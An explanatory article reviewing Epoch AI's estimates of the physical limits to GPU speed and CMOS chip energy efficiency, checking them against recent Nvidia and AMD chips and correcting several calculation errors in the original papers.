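# Epoch AI's estimates of the physical limits to GPU performance and chip energy efficiency

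## What does it mean for a chip to reach a physical limit?

Computer chips have improved for decades, largely because engineers kept making transistors smaller. These improvements must end somewhere, because a transistor cannot be smaller than an atom and uses some energy each time it switches. The distance to these limits matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence, whose recent growth has depended on enormous amounts of computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has published two estimates. In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu modelled when smaller transistors will stop making graphics processors faster, and estimated that this will happen between 2027 and 2035. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the most computation possible per joule of energy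 is roughly 200 times what a leading chip then achieved.

Both estimates address how much of the past growth in computing can be repeated with better chips of the present kind. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu make no claim about quantum or brain-like computers, and Ho and colleagues exclude optical, analogue and several other designs. A physical limit in this sense applies to one way of building computers, and another technology might exceed it. Ho and colleagues point out in their summary of the paper that if the limit is near, money spent on improving the present technology may soon bring much smaller returns.

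### Transistors, cores and precision

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, opens or closes a path for current between two others. Nearly all digital chips use CMOS, which pairs two complementary kinds of transistor so that one is off whenever the other is on. Little current flows while the pair holds its state, so the circuit uses most of its energy when it switches. A few transistors make a logic gate, and a few hundred make a circuit that multiplies two numbers only a few bits long.

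A graphics processing unit, or GPU, contains thousands of small arithmetic units called cores, which work in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, a task that splits into many independent calculations. Training a neural network splits in much the same way, so AI developers adopted GPUs. Newer GPUs also contain tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices and now perform most AI arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and the usual reference point in this literature, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon.

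Manufacturers label each chip generation with a process size in nanometres, but these labels are much smaller than the actual spacing between components. In the "3 nm" process, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart. Ho and colleagues estimate that transistors on the H100 are about 100 nanometres apart on average, roughly 200 times the spacing of the repeating pattern in a silicon crystal. Transistor spacing is therefore further from the atomic scale than the labels suggest, although the thinnest parts of a transistor are already far smaller than the gaps between transistors.

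Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. FP32 is a 32-bit floating-point format, which works like scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent; FP16 and FP4 use 16 and 4 bits. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. AI models work well with low-precision numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview updated in November 2026. The energy saving may be larger. Schoolbook multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so Ho and colleagues assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the bit length and that a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one.

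Gains from lower numerical precision don't come from smaller transistors, and developers can get them only once. Common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room for further reductions. Differences in precision also make performance figures hard to compare, and a FLOP/s figure means very little unless its precision is stated. The 2022 forecast is for FP32 operations outside the tensor cores, while the 2023 forecast is for 4-bit operations.

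### Speed, energy and price

The H100's speed is about 1e15 (a million billion) FP16 operations per second (FLOP/s). At its rated power of 700 watts, its energy efficiency is about 1.4e12 operations per joule (FLOP/J). Operations per dollar depend on how long the owner keeps the chip. Ho and colleagues assume a price of $30,000, a life of five years and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which adds about $3,000 to the cost. A chip that ran continuously would perform about 1.6e23 operations in that time, or about 5e18 per dollar.

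These measures can improve at different rates. A maker can speed up a single chip by making it larger and feeding it more power, without giving the buyer more operations per joule or per dollar. Epoch AI reports that speed per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which means it doubles about every year and a half. Operations per dollar have doubled only about every 2.5 years, and operations per joule about every 2.7. (The overview also puts the gain in energy efficiency at 40% a year, but doubling every 2.7 years is a gain of only 29% a year.) Part of the extra speed has come from chips that cost more and use more power. The price of Nvidia's flagship rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, and a single AI chip now draws around 1,000 watts.

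Prices could also keep falling after transistors stop shrinking. Manufacturers would spread the cost of their factories and designs over more years of production, and owners would have less reason to replace a working chip, a possibility that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu mention. But the cost of energy limits how far the price of computation can fall. If the H100 had been free, the five-year bill would have dropped from $33,000 to $3,000 for electricity, and a dollar would have bought eleven times as many operations. Any further gain would have required cheaper electricity or more operations per joule.

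### Why smaller transistors once improved everything

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to every two years, and this version became known as Moore's law. It describes the industry's progress in increasing the number of transistors on a chip. Chips became faster and more energy-efficient because of a second regularity, which Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues described in 1974.

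Under Dennard scaling, shrinking transistors made chips both faster and more energy-efficient. When every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 of its former length and the voltage falls in the same proportion, the area halves, so twice as many transistors fit on the chip. The capacitance, which determines how much charge the transistor needs to switch, also falls to 0.7. The energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third. The transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Its power, which is energy per switch times switches per second, falls to about half. Two new transistors therefore use as much power as one old one did in the same area, and the whole chip does nearly three times as much switching for the same power.

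Dennard scaling ended because supply voltages could not keep falling as transistors shrank. At low voltages a transistor no longer turns fully off, and current leaks through it, so voltages have stayed at around 0.7 volts. With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only in line with the capacitance, and a chip with twice the transistors runs hotter even at the same clock speed. Chipmakers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds and added cores instead. The World Economic Forum (2018) dated the end of Dennard scaling to about 2008, while others put it nearer to 2000.

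The effect shows up in Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, which tracks the number of operations computers perform per joule. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years since then. Koomey gives similar figures of 1.6 and 2.6 years in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, and attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD noted in Electronic Design in 2016 that doubling every year and a half multiplies efficiency a hundredfold in a decade. At one doubling every 2.7 years, efficiency grows by a factor of 13 over the same period.

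Koomey and Naffziger also argued that efficiency at full load had become the wrong measure for most machines, because a typical computer works at its peak only 1 or 2% of the time and better standby modes were still cutting average consumption quickly. Training a large AI model, however, keeps its chips busy for weeks, so the slower trend in full-load efficiency applies.

### The Landauer limit

Koomey's law cannot continue indefinitely for chips that erase information, because thermodynamics sets a minimum cost for doing so. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. A stored bit may be a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one and the entropy of the bit drops by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot decrease, and the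 surroundings must therefore gain at least that much, which at temperature T takes kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the sum is

1.38e-23 J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9e-21 J.

Ho and colleagues give the Landauer limit as 4e-21 joules, which is closer to kT than to the correct value, kT ln 2. The error has little effect because their model takes the energy per switch from a wide range of published estimates. Reversible computing avoids erasing information, so in principle the limit would not apply to it, but they leave it out of their estimate.

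According to Ho and colleagues, switching a single CMOS gate in modern hardware takes between 1e-16 and 1e-13 joules, or roughly 35,000 to 35 million times the Landauer limit.

A reliable chip has to use more energy per bit operation than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, partly because bits have to survive random thermal motion. The chance that heat pushes a bit over an energy barrier E falls roughly as e^(−E/kT). For a barrier of kT ln 2, this factor is one half, which would make a memory useless. At 10 kT it is about 5 in 100,000, and at 100 kT about 4e-44. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, which gives about 1.5e20 chances for an error every second, so the factor has to be extremely small. Ho and colleagues allow one to two orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit for reliability.

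That margin leaves most of the gap unexplained. CMOS represents a bit as charge on a small capacitor, formed by the transistor's gate and the wire leading to it. To change the bit, the circuit drains the charge, and nearly all the stored energy turns into heat. Discharging these capacitors accounts for much of the excess over Landauer's bound, according to *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026). Longer wires add to the excess. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 6e-13 joules, more than switching any gate in the tally, and the capacitance of a given length of wire barely changes as transistors shrink.

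Slower operation might let some devices reach the Landauer limit. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes simulations in which tiny magnetic switches reached it when erasure was slow enough. But *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements showing that the standard memory cell, a transistor with a capacitor, missed the limit even when erasure had effectively unlimited time. The researchers expect the same constraint in most modern electronics, which consists largely of transistors and capacitors. CMOS chips are therefore unlikely ever to reach the Landauer limit, and a realistic estimate of their maximum efficiency has to be based on the energy used by real switches and wires.

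### Earlier estimates

Before Epoch AI made its estimates, other forecasters had tried to predict how far chips could improve. In a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, according to Anson Ho's guide for Epoch AI. A millionfold fall takes about 20 halvings, or 50 years at that pace, and Cotra assumed that prices would level off by 2100.

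Physics accounts for a modest part of that number. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down the 144-fold fall in prices that Cotra thought might occur in the first 20 years. More efficient transistors contribute a factor of 3, and chip designs suited to AI, including lower precision, contribute a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 comes from economics: research costs spread over longer periods, lower sale prices once improvement slows, and economies of scale. Heim adds that Cotra regarded the price forecast as probably the least informed piece of the model. Even so, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the report, rates its assumed growth in computation per dollar as pretty close to Epoch AI's later figures. That comparison covers only a few years of growth, so it cannot test a limit that is decades away.

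In 2021, the writer Veedrac looked at transistor density. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu report Veedrac's conclusion as a likely improvement of 20 to 100 times, depending on whether manufacturers can stack layers of transistors without losing too much space to wiring and power supply. The lower figure roughly matches the industry's own road map for flat chips, which implied an increase from about 50 million transistors per square millimetre on the Nvidia GPUs of the time to about a billion by 2028. The H100 has about 100 million per square millimetre.

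They also cite Intel for a projection that chips will perform 1e15 FLOP/s around 2030, but this needs correcting. In the editorial that appears to be its source, Ann Kelleher, who headed technology development at Intel, projected that by the end of the decade people would on average have that much computing power "less than 1 millisecond away". She was forecasting access to computing, which a distant data centre could provide, and she gave no figure for a single chip and no precision. At FP16, the H100 had almost reached 1e15 FLOP/s in the year of the forecast.

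These estimates of price, density and speed cannot be converted into one another without further assumptions, so they can hardly confirm or contradict each other. Ho and colleagues saw a different weakness in estimates of energy efficiency. For example, in a 2005 paper, Michael Frank put the maximum for the technology of the day at around 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. He gave no range of uncertainty, so they could not tell whether later GPUs had proved his forecast wrong.

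## When will smaller transistors stop making GPUs faster?

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast gives both dates and speeds, so readers can check it against later chips. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu first fitted an equation for speed to data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They then extended past trends in chip design, stopping each one where they expected it to reach a physical limit. Speed here means peak FP32 performance, which a chip would reach only if its cores never had to wait for data.

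### From 21 features to two

The dataset covered about 150 features, of which 21 seemed plausible predictors of speed. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu dropped five that correlated too weakly with FLOP/s and seven that had changed too irregularly over the years to extrapolate. Three more went because they had no separate effect. A chip's transistor count, for example, rises because its transistors get smaller. That left the number of cores, the process size, the clock speed and three properties of the memory. The final equation uses only cores and process size:

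log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log10(cores) − 0.397 × log10(process size in nm)

Doubling the cores therefore raises speed by 89%, and halving the process size raises it by 32%. The number of cores alone accounts for 93.6% of the variation in the logarithm of speed (the R-squared). Adding process size raises this to 95.0%, and using all six features raises it to 96.8%.

The H100 is newer than any chip in the dataset. It has 16,896 cores, according to *H100 white paper*, and Nvidia has its chips made on a "4 nm" process. The equation gives

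10.067 + 0.919 × 4.228 − 0.397 × 0.602 ≈ 13.71,

or about 5.2e13 FLOP/s. Nvidia (2023) lists 6.7e13, so the estimate is about a quarter too low.

Part of the close fit comes from the way manufacturers calculate peak speed. They multiply the number of cores by the operations each core performs per clock cycle and by the clock speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, has 21,760 cores, each doing up to two operations per cycle at 2.407 billion cycles a second. That gives 1.05e14 FLOP/s, the speed Nvidia lists. Clock speeds have grown far less than core counts, so core counts were bound to predict peak speed well.

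The number of cores in future chips is harder to predict than their process size. A steady trend over time accounts for 88% of the variation in process size but only 41% of the variation in core counts, because manufacturers sell small and large GPUs in the same year.

### Two limits and two kinks

In the dataset, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and the process size halved every 4.8 years. According to the equation, the increase in cores accounts for about four-fifths of the resulting growth in speed. That share understates the importance of smaller transistors, which make room for more cores. If the number of cores stayed the same, going from 4 nm to 1.5 nm would make a chip only about 1.5 times as fast.

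Epoch AI collected published estimates of the smallest possible process size, which range from 0.5 nm, the spacing of the repeating pattern in a silicon crystal, to 3 nm for the length of a transistor's gate. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on a hard lower limit of about 0.7 nm, close to the size of the thinnest part of a prototype transistor from 2020. Heat or quantum tunnelling (electrons leaking through barriers that should stop them) might end progress earlier, so they used a range of possible limits with a median of 1.5 nm and nearly all of the range below 3 nm.

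When transistors stop shrinking, manufacturers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each one. GPUs in the dataset had between 600,000 and 40 million transistors per core, and those used for large AI experiments had at least 2.6 million. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that the lowest workable number per core is between 600,000 and 2.6 million, with a median of about 1.35 million.

The model forecasts that GPU speed will grow at its historical pace until transistors reach their smallest size, and then more slowly, through additional cores alone. Once cores also reach their smallest size, speed stops growing, because the model includes no other source of progress.

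Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing new values for the two limits. To project the speed of the fastest GPUs, they extrapolated from the chips with the smallest transistors and the most cores. In these runs, the median date when transistors stopped shrinking was 2030, and for cores it was 2033. GPU speed levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s.

A second version, for the median GPU, put the two dates at 2034 and 2039 and the final speed at 3e14 to 5e15 FLOP/s. The two forecasts would together make the median GPU faster than the best one, which is impossible. They differ because median GPUs had been doubling in speed every 2.34 years and top GPUs only every 2.69. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspect that the best chips have already become harder to improve while ordinary ones are still catching up, so they trust the forecast for top GPUs more. That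 choice is sensible, but the mismatch shows a weakness in the model. The same physical limits produced final speeds several times apart, so the predicted final speed depends heavily on the trend before it.

### A missing price

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also forecast that the final generation of GPUs will deliver between 1e22 and 1e23 operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. Three years is about 9.5e7 seconds, and a chip that performs 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s completes 9.5e21 to 9.5e22 operations in that time. The published figure is therefore the total output of one chip, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu seem to have forgotten to divide it by the chip's price.

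The RTX 5090 went on sale at $1,999, as The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs* reported. At that price the corrected sum is

(9.5e21 to 9.5e22 operations) ÷ $1,999 ≈ 4.7e18 to 4.7e19 operations per dollar.

With a data-centre chip at $30,000, the result is 3.2e17 to 3.2e18. Including the cost of electricity would lower both figures somewhat. For the RTX 5090, which draws 575 watts, three years of continuous use at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $1,500. The published range is therefore too high by a factor of at least 2,000. This doesn't affect the speed forecast, which doesn't use prices.

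### Process size is not a size

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu collected limits on the physical dimensions of a transistor, such as the length of its gate, but their model applies these limits to process size, which is the manufacturer's label. They acknowledge that process size "seems to be a made-up term", but they kept it because it had closely tracked the transistor's smallest dimension in the past and because they had little data on the newest designs. One critic argued that they should have used transistor density, which is available for most past processes.

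The process label fell from 8 nm for Nvidia's RTX 3090 (2020) to 4 nm for its RTX 4090 (2022). If the label measured a length, transistor density would have quadrupled. Nvidia's published specifications imply that it rose by a factor of 2.8, from 45 million to 125 million transistors per square millimetre.

The mismatch will probably get worse. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, regularly forecasts chip dimensions. Its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Lithography* (2020) labels the generation expected in 2028 "1.5" and the one expected in 2034 "0.7 eq". These match the median and the floor of Epoch AI's range. Yet both generations have gates 12 nm long and a wire half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nm. A chip could therefore go from Epoch AI's median limit to its absolute limit without any change in these dimensions.

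The research organisation imec expects transistor density to keep rising well past the date at which Epoch AI's curve goes flat. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038, CFET transistors become viable*, imec expects a "0.3 nm" process by 2038. That label is smaller than the spacing of silicon's crystal pattern, but neighbouring gates will still be 39 nm apart, compared with about 48 nm today. Most of the gain in density comes from making the basic logic cells shorter, partly by placing one transistor on top of another. On imec's figures, the area of a cell falls by a factor of about 3.2 by 2038, so density doubles roughly every seven years, far more slowly than under Moore's law.

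The forecast date for the end of shrinking is better supported than the reasoning behind it. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020) also forecast that the main dimensions would stop shrinking around 2028, with no room for further shrinking in two dimensions after 2031. A transistor with a gate shorter than about 12 nm no longer switches off properly, and the gates cannot move much closer together because each transistor needs about 14 nm for its electrical contact. The roadmap's forecast rests on these limits, not on the size of an atom.

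Veedrac revisited the 2021 estimate of transistor density four years later and found that the road map had moved its 8 nm half-pitch from 2028 to 2033. One explanation is that manufacturers found easier ways to save space. Moving the power lines to the back of the chip, for instance, makes each cell smaller without shrinking any transistor. The delay might therefore mean that shrinking transistors has become too difficult, or only that it has become less urgent. Veedrac left that open, but thought the evidence as a whole favoured the view that Moore's law was in trouble.

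Part of that evidence was the slow growth in transistor density. The 3 nm processes of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's leading chips, had raised the density of the densest chips by only about 35%. SemiWiki also finds that logic density is growing more slowly, and expects it to reach about 757 million transistors per square millimetre by 2034.

GPUs keep data close to their cores in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory whose cells have almost stopped shrinking. TSMC and Intel both promised an improvement of just under 20% for their 2 nm-class processes, after a long period with hardly any. Veedrac admitted underestimating this problem. If memory filled half a chip, doubling the density of the logic alone would reduce the chip's area by only a quarter.

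### Stacking, size and heat

Epoch AI's model leaves out 3D designs, which stack layers of transistors or whole chips, so its plateau is too low if manufacturers can stack circuits cheaply. IEEE expects stacking to replace shrinking as the main way to increase density. But IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023) warns that stacking needs many more manufacturing steps, and that the defect rate in each step would have to fall about tenfold with every generation. Defect rates have been falling much more slowly.

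A manufacturer can also make the chip larger. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought this would hardly change their result. They argued that the trend in core counts already includes the growth of chips, and that a tenfold increase in area would raise speed only by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. This figure comes from Pollack's rule, which applies when designers make a single core more complex. On a GPU, the extra area would hold more cores, as they say in a footnote, and by their equation ten times the cores would give 8.3 times the speed.

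Their conclusion is still right for a single piece of silicon, but for a different reason. The machines that print chips can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, and the RTX 5090's chip already covers 750. The newest machines can expose only half that area. Larger GPUs therefore have to combine several pieces of silicon. The buyer pays for each piece, so this does little to lower the price of computation.

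Heat lowers performance, and the model has no term for it, although some of the size limits it uses take heat into account. In its 2020 road map, IEEE projected that processors in 2034 could run at 2.9 billion cycles a second, but would average only 0.8 billion if the heat from each square millimetre had to stay constant. Peak FLOP/s is proportional to clock speed, so such a chip would deliver little more than a quarter of its nominal FLOP/s. Stacking transistors makes the problem worse because it puts more of them under the same surface.

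Hobbhahn told critics that he did not expect progress to stop completely. He thought manufacturers would find ways to compensate when transistors stopped shrinking, and that some ideas he had heard of since publication, which he had not added to the model, might delay the limits. His view is easier to defend than the forecast's flat line, which results from including only two sources of progress in the model.

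### Chips that have already passed 1e14

At least two GPUs had exceeded the lower end of the forecast range by early 2025. AMD's MI300X, a data-centre chip from 2023, performs 1.63e14 FP32 operations per second without its matrix units, AMD's equivalent of tensor cores. The RTX 5090 followed with 1.05e14. The equation underestimates both:

| GPU | Cores | Process label | Speed from the equation (FLOP/s) | Manufacturer's figure (FLOP/s) |
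|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,896 | 4 nm | 5.2e13 | 6.7e13 |
| RTX 4090 | 16,384 | 4 nm | 5.0e13 | 8.3e13 |
| RTX 5090 | 21,760 | 4 nm | 6.5e13 | 1.05e14 |
| MI300X | 19,456 | 5 nm | 5.4e13 | 1.63e14 |

The MI300X is three times as fast as the equation implies, partly because AMD doubled the number of FP32 operations that each group of cores performs per cycle (AMD, 2024). A count of cores doesn't capture this gain. The chip also uses stacking to combine eight computing dies, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu excluded stacked designs. The RTX 5090 is a fairer test because it is a single, unstacked chip.

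These results are consistent with the forecast that growth will end somewhere between 1e14 and 1e15 FLOP/s. The MI300X would have to become six times as fast to reach the upper end. But the results rule out the simulated futures in which speed levels off just above 1e14, and they suggest that the final speed will be in the upper part of the range or beyond it. Even without smaller transistors, GPUs could get faster. If Nvidia divided the RTX 5090's 92 billion transistors into cores of 1.35 million each, the chip would have about 68,000 cores, and the equation would give 1.9e14 FLOP/s.

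Nvidia has not moved in that direction, however. Its flagship gaming GPUs went from 2.7 million transistors per core in 2020 to 4.7 million in 2022 and 4.2 million in 2025. In the model, cores need to become much smaller only after transistors stop shrinking, so these figures don't contradict it yet.

The same three cards support Epoch AI's main claim, that GPUs improve mostly because transistors shrink. Between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 4090, Nvidia moved to a denser process, and speed rose 2.3-fold on a slightly smaller chip. The RTX 5090 uses the same process as the RTX 4090 and is only 27% faster, with 23% more silicon and 28% more power. Over the whole period, speed doubled about every 2.8 years, close to the 2.69 years in the forecast.

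Later FP32 figures may be a poor test of the forecast, because makers of AI chips now give priority to the low-precision matrix arithmetic that AI developers mostly use. AMD rates its newer MI350X at 1.44e14 FP32 FLOP/s, 12% less than the MI300X, but its matrix units are 76% faster at FP16. The lower FP32 figure therefore did AMD little harm, and the FP32 record could remain unbroken for years while transistors continued to shrink.

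## How much more computation can a joule buy?

Low-precision arithmetic is also the starting point of Epoch AI's second estimate. Ho and colleagues wanted an optimistic upper bound on energy efficiency, so they chose 4-bit operations, which use the least energy. They assumed a chip optimised for efficiency as far as physics allows and added up the energy it needs to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

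energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre of wire × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The efficiency in FLOP/J is one divided by this sum. Earlier estimates of the limit mostly considered transistors and neglected wires, although Magen and colleagues had attributed about half of a processor's switching energy to its wires in 2004. Ho and colleagues think the share has grown since.

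### Switching the transistors

Ho and colleagues use a range of 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules for the energy per switch, or about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. Published estimates run from 3e-20 to 6e-19 joules. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 4e-19 joules, but adds that neural networks could use less energy per switch because they tolerate some errors.

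The number of switches comes from the design of a 4-bit multiplier. It has 16 AND gates of 6 transistors each, 8 full adders of 28 each and 4 half adders of 12 each, or 368 transistors in total. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300, because engineers can usually save a few transistors by designing the circuit as a whole. About 10% of a chip's transistors typically switch in any one clock cycle, so the lowest estimate is 30 switches per operation.

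Real chips also need circuits that control the arithmetic and supply it with data. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it completes per cycle. If a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, that is still about ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need. The upper estimate therefore assumes 3,000 transistors, ten times as many as in the 4-bit multiplier, and assumes that all of them switch.

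### Charging the wires

The capacitance of on-chip wires is about 2e-10 farads per metre and barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation could reduce the capacitance at most fourfold, and the best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Ho and colleagues still allow for a tenfold reduction, to 2e-11 farads per metre.

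They infer the length of the wires from the H100's power consumption. At 700 watts and 1.83 billion cycles a second, the chip uses 3.8e-7 joules per cycle. Suppose that all of this energy goes into charging wires at 1 volt, with one wire for each of the 80 billion transistors and 10% of them active. The average wire is then

3.8e-7 J ÷ (0.1 × 8e10 × 2e-10 F/m × 1 V²) ≈ 2.4e-7 m,

or 240 nanometres, five times the 48 nm between neighbouring gates. (The paper prints 8e11 transistors at this step, but its result requires 8e10.) Ho and colleagues assume that this ratio of five will hold for smaller transistors. For the upper bound they take IEEE's projection of 38 nm between gates in 2037, which gives wires of 190 nm. For the lower bound they use a spacing of 2.5 nm, five times the smallest published gate width, and get 12.5 nm.

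Each switch charges at least one wire, so the number of wires has the same range as the number of switches, 30 to 3,000.

Voltage matters more than the other wire properties because energy use in the model depends on the square of the voltage. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and IEEE projects 0.6. Swanson and Meindl derived a theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when it is on as when it is off. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy savings. Some of the other work they cite finds that circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, while some finds that practical chips need at least 0.5. Ho and colleagues settled on a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

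### Leakage

The model omits leakage through transistors that are switched off. Older transistors leaked about 10 nanoamperes each, and 80 billion of them would waste 520 watts, most of the H100's power budget. In the 2010s chipmakers adopted FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current far better. Ho and colleagues estimate that with FinFETs the whole chip leaks about 0.01 watts. They calculate that an ideal future chip would leak at most 2.4e-5 watts, while switching would use about 0.01 watts at 1e14 FLOP/s and an efficiency of 1e16 FLOP/J. At the H100's real FP16 speed, switching would use ten times as much power, so leakage would matter even less.

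Leakage is harder to ignore at the lowest voltages in the range. The formula Ho and colleagues use to reject 0.036 volts implies that a transistor at 0.1 volts carries at most 46 times as much current when on as when off. A circuit at that voltage has to leak heavily or switch slowly, and a slow circuit leaks for longer during each operation. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is negligible only if the voltage stays high enough.

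### From the ranges to the 200-fold figure

The ranges span orders of magnitude, so the natural midpoint of each is the square root of the product of its two ends:

| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3e-20 to 1e-18 J | 1.7e-19 J |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance | 2e-11 to 2e-10 F/m | 6.3e-11 F/m |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
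| Wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

At these midpoints the two terms are almost equal:

- Transistors: 1.7e-19 × 300 ≈ 5.2e-17 J
- Wires: 6.3e-11 × 4.9e-8 × 300 × 0.245² ≈ 5.5e-17 J

The sum is about 1.1e-16 joules per operation, or 9.3e15 FLOP/J.

Ho and colleagues report about half that, 4.7e15 FLOP/J. Their figure is the geometric mean of the results of a simulation that draws each quantity at random from its range, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The mean is lower because a decrease in one energy term cannot offset a proportionally equal increase in the other. If switching uses ten times its midpoint energy and wires use a tenth of theirs, the total is about five times as high as with both at their midpoints, and it is about as high if the two are reversed. The simulation also lets the quantities vary together to an unknown degree,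 which spreads the results further.

The paper miscalculates the range for the wire term alone. It multiplies by the voltage instead of its square and gets 1.5e13 to 1.3e18 FLOP/J, when the correct range is 2.4e13 to 1.3e19 FLOP/J. The mistake doesn't seem to affect the headline estimate. Without the square, the midpoints would give only 3.6e15 FLOP/J, which is already below the published mean, and the simulation would have lowered it further.

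Ho and colleagues convert the limit to 16 bits to compare it with the H100, assuming that energy grows with the square of the bit length. This lowers the limit to 4.7e15 ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9e14 FLOP/J, about 207 times the H100's 1.4e12. The simulated results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about five. Dividing and multiplying 207 by five gives a range of 41 to about 1,000, which they round to "50 to 1000x" in their summary.

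Comparing the H100 with the model also shows where a 200-fold improvement would have to come from. If 10% of its transistors are active, the H100 switches roughly 14,800 per FP16 operation, while the model's midpoint for a 16-bit operation is 4,800. Switching fewer transistors cuts energy by a factor of three. Wires a fifth as long cut it by another factor of five, lower capacitance by three, and reducing the voltage from 1 volt to 0.245 by 17. Together these changes make the wire term about 800 times smaller than the H100's energy per operation. Adding the energy of the transistors halves the gain to about 400, and the simulation halves it again to about 200.

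The estimate therefore depends mostly on lower voltages and shorter wires, which together contribute a factor of about 80. Their individual contributions are uncertain, because the H100 probably runs nearer to 0.7 volts than 1. At 0.7 volts, the same calculation would give a wire length of about 490 nm, and each change would contribute a factor of eight to ten.

### Does a 4-bit operation need a sixteenth of the energy?

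Newer chips perform both 4-bit and 16-bit operations, so they provide a test of the conversion from 4 to 16 bits. According to Epoch AI's rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed. Going from 16 bits to 4 should therefore make a chip four times as fast at the same power, while the model implies 16 times as fast.

The speeds below come from Nvidia's specifications for eight-GPU servers. They are "dense" figures, which count only operations the chip performs. Nvidia also advertises higher "sparse" figures, which include operations the chip skips because they involve zeros. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the power of the B200, a chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at about 1,000 watts. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 1,200 watts for its successor, the B300. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that Rubin, the generation that entered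 production in 2026, draws up to 2,300 watts. The last two columns show how many times more efficient each chip would have to become to reach the limit.

| Chip | FP16 (FLOP/J) | FP4 (FLOP/J) | Gain from 16 to 4 bits | Headroom at 16 bits | Headroom at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4e12 | no FP4 | – | 210 | – |
| B200 | 2.3e12 | 9.0e12 | 4.0 | 130 | 520 |
| B300 | 1.9e12 | 1.1e13 | 6.0 | 160 | 420 |
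| Rubin | 1.7e12 | 1.5e13 | 8.8 | 170 | 310 |

The B200 follows the rule of thumb exactly, and no chip comes close to a 16-fold gain. The B200 therefore seems to have four times as much room for improvement at 4 bits as at 16 bits.

The square rule applies to the multiplier, which uses only part of a chip's energy. Ho and colleagues put the arithmetic of an FP16 operation at about 150 femtojoules (1.5e-13 joules), while the H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per operation in total. Much of the rest goes into moving numbers, and that energy grows only in proportion to the number of bits. If using a quarter as many bits cut the arithmetic energy 16-fold and the other 550 femtojoules fourfold, the total would drop to about 147 femtojoules, making the chip about 4.8 times as efficient.

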